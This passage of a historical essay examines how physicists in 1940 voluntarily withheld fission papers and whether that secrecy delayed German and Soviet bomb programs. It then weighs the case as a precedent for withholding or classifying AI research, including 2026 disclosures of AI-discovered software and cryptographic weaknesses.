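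Ord gives no reference for the publication, and he probably has the journal wrong. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated in 1939–40 that slightly enriched uranium could sustain a chain reaction when combined with graphite or heavy hydrogen. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) cites a 1940 paper by the pair in a Soviet physics journal. The *Physical Review* did print a Soviet letter on fission that year, but it was by Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, who reported that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. Ord may have confused this letter with Zeldovich and Khariton's work.

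The rest of Ord's account fits with Weart's. The Soviet physicists set graphite aside because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. Such mixtures do not work with graphite unless the uranium is enriched, and nobody could yet enrich it in quantity. In July 1939 Szilard had found a better arrangement, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the graphite, which let neutrons slow down away from the uranium-238 that would otherwise capture many of them. In 1943 the Soviet physicists thought of the lattice almost immediately once spies had reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium.

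Fermi's figure alone would therefore have done little for the Soviet physicists. They would have learned more from the reactor paper that Szilard held back in February 1940, assuming its calculations used his lattice. The paper might have given them the idea of a lattice three years early. It might also have helped the Germans, who ran most of their reactor experiments with alternating layers of uranium and moderator.

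### Plutonium

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper titled "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner argued that when uranium-238 captured a neutron in a reactor, it would change in several steps into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. He did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official policy was coming. Turner then wrote to the *Physical Review* and had his paper held, again without the involvement of Breit's subcommittee.

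Three weeks later, while Breit was still recruiting editors, McMillan and Abelson published their paper on element 93, now called neptunium. It showed experimentally that bombarding uranium with neutrons produces the element, which was the first step in Turner's scheme. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, British scientists were so annoyed that Britain protested officially through its embassy. Anyone who read the paper with reactors in mind could have worked out most of what Turner had agreed to withhold.

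Germany reached the plutonium idea in July 1940, according to Ord. Walker credits it to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, who realized that a running reactor would produce a substance with the explosive properties of uranium-235. The date is suspiciously soon after the Berkeley paper appeared, but Ord thinks that countries that had not yet made the discovery overlooked the paper at the time. Either way, withholding Turner's paper kept the idea from Germany for about two months at most.

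Ord dates the British version to early 1941. This is hard to reconcile with the embassy's protest, since British scientists must have seen in 1940 that neptunium mattered. Perhaps they recognized the danger before they had worked out the theory.

The Soviet Union learned of plutonium from spies in the United States in 1943. Its physicists only then found McMillan and Abelson's paper, which had been in print for three years, and got further details from it. They might also have overlooked Turner's paper if it had been published, although Turner, unlike McMillan and Abelson, spelled out the connection with atomic energy.

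German scientists isolated neptunium sometime before May 1941 and looked for plutonium, but they had no neutron source strong enough to produce a detectable amount. The Berkeley letters on plutonium (element 94), which the *Physical Review* held back that year, would have confirmed that the element existed. They are the only results known to have been withheld that Germany wanted and could not obtain for itself, and Breit very probably helped withhold them. But publishing the letters would not have given Germany the reactor it needed to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

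### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

Withholding papers also left a visible gap in the journals. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets realized that the United States must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists and chemists had stopped publishing. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* says instead that a Russian expert concluded from the shortage of articles in 1940 and 1941 that the Americans had made the subject secret.

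The expert was almost certainly Flerov, who by early 1942 was in the armed forces and trying to get nuclear research restarted. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books reports that Flerov found no new American papers on nuclear physics, rightly concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The later date is more plausible for a firm conclusion, because Breit began writing to editors only in June 1940 and a few missing papers that year would have been weak evidence. Some Soviet physicists may have become suspicious earlier, though. The bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, as saying that the lack of an American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's 1940 discovery helped convince them.

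The letter's effect is also uncertain. Flerov had first written to Kurchatov, his former superior, and received no answer. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the second letter. By then Soviet intelligence had also obtained better evidence, the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume uranium work, and in April 1943 Kurchatov became head of a new laboratory. Chernyshev (2025) of the Russian nuclear weapons center at Sarov calls the role of intelligence from 1941 to 1945 paramount.

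Soviet physicists had also used published papers to argue for military work. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the defense ministry to organize this work, citing recent research, most of it published abroad. The government therefore did not need Flerov's inference to know that a bomb might be possible.

Even if Flerov's letter brought the decision forward, the Soviet bomb probably arrived no sooner. The project had about 20 scientists in 1943 and remained small until after Hiroshima. Chernyshev thinks an earlier decision to speed it up would hardly have helped, because the Soviet Union lacked natural uranium.

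Breit's scheme was also not the only cause of the gap that Flerov noticed. By 1942 many of the missing authors were working on secret projects. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have hidden their disappearance.

### Delay at home

Ord's account suggests how the secrecy of Breit and Briggs could have delayed the American project by what *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls "a significant time". The British had worked out that a uranium-235 bomb must use fast neutrons, because slow ones would let the uranium blow apart before much of it had reacted. The Americans went two years without considering this approach. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had responded to the MAUD report, and found that Briggs had filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant told Lawrence about the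 results, and the two pressed Washington to act.

Secrecy may have slowed the graphite work as well. In early 1941 Szilard repeatedly sent graphite manufacturers suggestions for detecting and removing boron. Staff at National Carbon, the largest of them, could only guess what the graphite was for, and the company replied that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. It might have refused anyway, since the work was expensive and Szilard was a small customer. A year later, a physicist from the project offered National Carbon the highest priority in war production, and the company's scientists were soon helping to purify the graphite.

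These delays came from secrecy inside the project and toward its suppliers, not from the review of journal papers, though Breit and Briggs were involved in both. On the available evidence, secrecy as a whole probably delayed the American bomb more than it delayed a German one.

### How far the causal claim can go

According to Walker and Park, no major German decision resulted from the lack of an American paper. The army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite. It also knew that a reactor could produce an explosive before it decided against an industrial effort.

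The combined silence may have mattered more than the withholding of any one paper. Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important secrets, because governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work. In the winter of 1941–42, the German army was asking whether uranium work would lead to an application in the foreseeable future. If American journals had published Szilard's reactor calculations, Turner's prediction and the Berkeley evidence for plutonium over the previous 18 months, the army might have been more optimistic.

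That is possible, but hard to test. The army's own experts had already given it an optimistic report, and its objections concerned time and materials, which American papers could not have supplied. The Americans had not yet built a working reactor either. Withholding the papers may have delayed the idea of plutonium in Germany by about two months and the idea of the lattice in the Soviet Union by perhaps as much as three years. Neither delay can be shown to have changed when a country could build a bomb.

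## How is the case used in debates about publishing AI research?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general name to the danger that Szilard and Breit saw in fission papers. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. He distinguished data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details such as the genome of a virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to get a capable person started. One of his examples of an idea hazard is making a bomb from a fission reaction.

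Fermi's figure for carbon was a data hazard in this sense, while Turner's route to plutonium and Szilard's lattice were idea hazards. AI research produces both kinds of hazard. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are data that anyone with suitable hardware can run. A better way to train a model is an idea that may take only a paragraph to describe.

AI researchers argued over withholding research in 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, issued nonbinding recommendations that authors discuss possible harms in their papers, laboratories look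 for such harms early, and conferences consider them in peer review.

### Who cites the fission case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern matters that arose after the bomb, such as deterrence, arms control and international inspection. A smaller group deals with the years before the bomb, and these works disagree about secrecy. In describing that disagreement, Hatz credits the physicists' secrecy to Szilard and does not mention Breit.

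Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, examines Szilard's attempt to act early against a technological threat. According to Hatz, Grace found that his success was limited or ambiguous, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could do. This fits the record, since Szilard helped convince Breit. But because the study centers on Szilard, it is less useful for explaining why Breit's attempt worked.

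Ord draws a more pessimistic lesson in his 2022 report. He argues that even a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety research. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system. His evidence is Soviet spying on a secret military project, which a committee that reviews journal papers is neither able nor meant to prevent.

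*International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, examines the American and international proposals of 1944–1951 for controlling atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organizations and undermine the trust needed for cooperation. They too mainly describe government secrecy, but the point about deliberation also applies to the men who ran the voluntary scheme. Briggs kept a British report from the scientists who needed it, and Breit left Szilard out of the reviewing.

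Hatz defends such comparisons against the common objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Writers also use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem possible, none of which requires a close match. Breit's scheme can serve the last purpose well because it shows that competing scientists once agreed to withhold results without a law requiring it. A proposal to copy the scheme, however, does require today's conditions to match those of 1940.

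### From restraint to classification

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the physicists' restraint to introduce their discussion of classifying AI research. They describe scientists first withholding results and the government later making the secrecy permanent. They then propose the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information on nuclear weapons, as a model for AI, comparing chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They credit the restraint to Szilard and quote Fermi's remark, published posthumously in 1955, that physicists started the secrecy, not generals or security officers. Their account leaves out Breit's committee.

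The paper also repeats the claim that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the German project significantly, although the German army knew about the impurities in its graphite when it chose heavy water. It suggests that nuclear secrecy may have worked, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and there are no widely publicized reports of anyone else having them. But it also points out that atomic weapons required infrastructure. The difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium may explain the small number of nuclear states better than secrecy does, and a new algorithm doesn't require that kind of industrial plant.

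Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Academic research would have strong protection, and commercial research might have less. Breit's scheme avoided this problem because editors and authors agreed to it, and the First Amendment restrains only the government. The case therefore supports voluntary review more directly than it supports classification.

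In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international halt to the development of superintelligence. One of the paper's 28 mechanisms is prepublication review. Organizations and researchers likely to do restricted work would have to submit their results to inspectors before publishing, and automated classifiers might speed up the checks. Scher cites two precedents, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of certain patent applications. The discussion doesn't mention Breit or Szilard.

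Breit's reviewers accepted that the research had been legitimate and asked whether printing it would help an enemy, while Scher's inspectors would check whether somebody had done forbidden research. A person who had knowingly broken the rules would have little reason to submit the paper, so this kind of review would mostly catch accidental violations.

### How well the conditions match

Breit needed the cooperation of a modest number of editors, but an AI researcher can post a preprint or release code without asking one. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip, to develop. A small group could therefore find something worth withholding without any reviewer knowing that it existed.

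But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at full scale takes computing power that few organizations have. An outsider's preprint may resemble Turner's paper on plutonium, which made a prediction that nobody could confirm without expensive equipment. This supports the reply that frontier AI research is concentrated enough to control. Scher estimates that frontier companies employ thousands of technical staff. Unlike Breit, these companies can stop a paper before it reaches any journal or preprint server.

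The companies are also commercial rivals, so they have reasons other than safety to keep secrets. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the size, training data and training method of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason counted. Because of this rivalry, withholding research is easier to arrange than it was in 1940, but claims that it is done for safety are harder to believe.

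Withholding papers also does not stop rivals from learning from an AI model that is sold to the public. American laboratories did not face this problem in 1940, because they were not selling the public access to reactors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through fraudulent accounts, that extract a model's capabilities to reproduce them in another model. The company estimates that its new defenses have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent.

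The need for credit is probably less of an obstacle to withholding research for AI company researchers than it was for young physicists. Breit could promise physicists only that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. An AI company can reward unpublished work because it already pays its researchers and knows what they have found. Doctoral students have no such employer, and even company researchers may need a public record if they want to move to a university.

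The hardest condition to reproduce is agreement on what is dangerous. Breit's subcommittee covered one narrow subject, yet specialists still overlooked the significance of the neptunium paper. In AI, a better training method might improve both a medical assistant and a hacking tool. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should restrict and says predicting the effects of a research project is inherently difficult. Agreement is easier when a result does one recognizable kind of damage, such as exposing a flaw in software or breaking a cipher.

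### What companies already withhold

The companies' most detailed practices are in this narrower area. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software. The company tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes details. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew that 629 of them, or about 12 percent, had been patched.

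The policy has a clearer purpose than Breit's scheme did, because maintainers can use the delay to fix the flaws, while waiting could not change how uranium behaved. The policy also sets time limits, whereas the physicists did not know when they could publish. Only a small share of the flaws have been patched, which suggests that Claude finds them faster than people can repair them, although some of the reports may have been recent.

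Anthropic followed a similar procedure for cryptographic research in the summer of 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company consulted academics to confirm its findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. One finding was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The company told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and announced it on a public standards mailing list when it released the results.

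### The lattice papers of November 2026

The best recent case to compare with Breit's procedure began on 16 November 2026, when Anthropic sent several cryptographers and the US government draft papers on lattice cryptography. This encryption is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had produced the results. The most important was a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the structured lattices that underlie two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

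Some of the recipients belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the panel's launch on 29 November. Anthropic published the papers the next day, and the panel released an assessment dated the same day. Outside experts had seen the work two weeks before publication, and other researchers could check it afterward.

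CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why publication posed little immediate danger. Let *n* be the size of each structured component of the lattice and *k* the number of components. If *k* stays fixed, the cost of the attack grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. To see what this means, ignore the multiple and use logarithms to base 2:

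| *n* | Exponential cost, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial cost, *n* to the power log₂ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

Security therefore rises much more slowly with *n* than it would if the computation needed for the attack grew exponentially. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by increasing *k*, and the real attack needs an enormous amount of computation that the table leaves out. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations. Earlier attacks need far less computation but are still far from practical.

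Publication may help an attacker in the long run, because the panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but it also lets the standards bodies prepare alternatives. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic published the papers so that outside researchers could check them, and that three of the papers increased confidence in a slower type of lattice encryption. Anthropic is not reported to have withheld any of the lattice results.

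As in Breit's scheme, specialists read dangerous-looking work before the public did but had no legal power over it. However, Breit's subcommittee could keep a paper out of print, while Anthropic chose its own reviewers and kept the decision to publish. There is no reason to think that anyone was copying the 1940 scheme, since CIRG's assessment does not mention the physicists and cryptographers have their own tradition of disclosing attacks responsibly.

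### The findings that stayed secret

Anthropic and OpenAI did withhold other cryptographic findings. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new standards.

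| | Breit's scheme, 1940 | Lattice papers, November 2026 | Other findings, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the work for review | Journal editors | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who was consulted | Six scientists, five of whom also advised the government | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What happened | Some papers held until after the war | Papers published after two weeks | Methods withheld |
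| Promise of later release | Yes, with original dates | Not needed | None announced |

The companies describe consultation rather than an order, so this looks like voluntary withholding, but the government was more involved than in 1940. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said questions about why the details were not public were for the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

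The companies say they look for such weaknesses to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States do AI research. That makes keeping a weakness secret for long risky, since another laboratory may find it too, as Anthropic and OpenAI had just shown by finding theirs separately.

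Defenders cannot act, however, unless somebody warns them, and a warning reveals part of the secret. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to new encryption. According to Matishak and Martin's report for The Record, *Feds* (2026), the NSA's guidance listed several cryptographic methods to be removed, including some widely used to secure websites, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also without describing the discoveries.

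Outsiders started guessing at once, and Soghoian (2026) collected their theories in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of methods that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the Financial Times had reported where the discoveries came from by 3 December, two days before the companies confirmed it.

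Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to a topic can increase the risk even if the details stay secret. Soviet physicists had inferred from missing papers that America had a secret project, but in December 2026 people were guessing which cipher to attack. The companies gave another clue when they moved the replacement of their systems' encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

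Secrecy also made it harder for others to decide how quickly to replace their encryption. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He warns that rushing to replace encryption could be expensive and take important systems offline. Hospitals and banks have to weigh that risk against a weakness nobody will describe to them. Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about deliberation applies more clearly here than to the fission papers, because readers of the *Physical Review* in 1940 did not have to replace anything.
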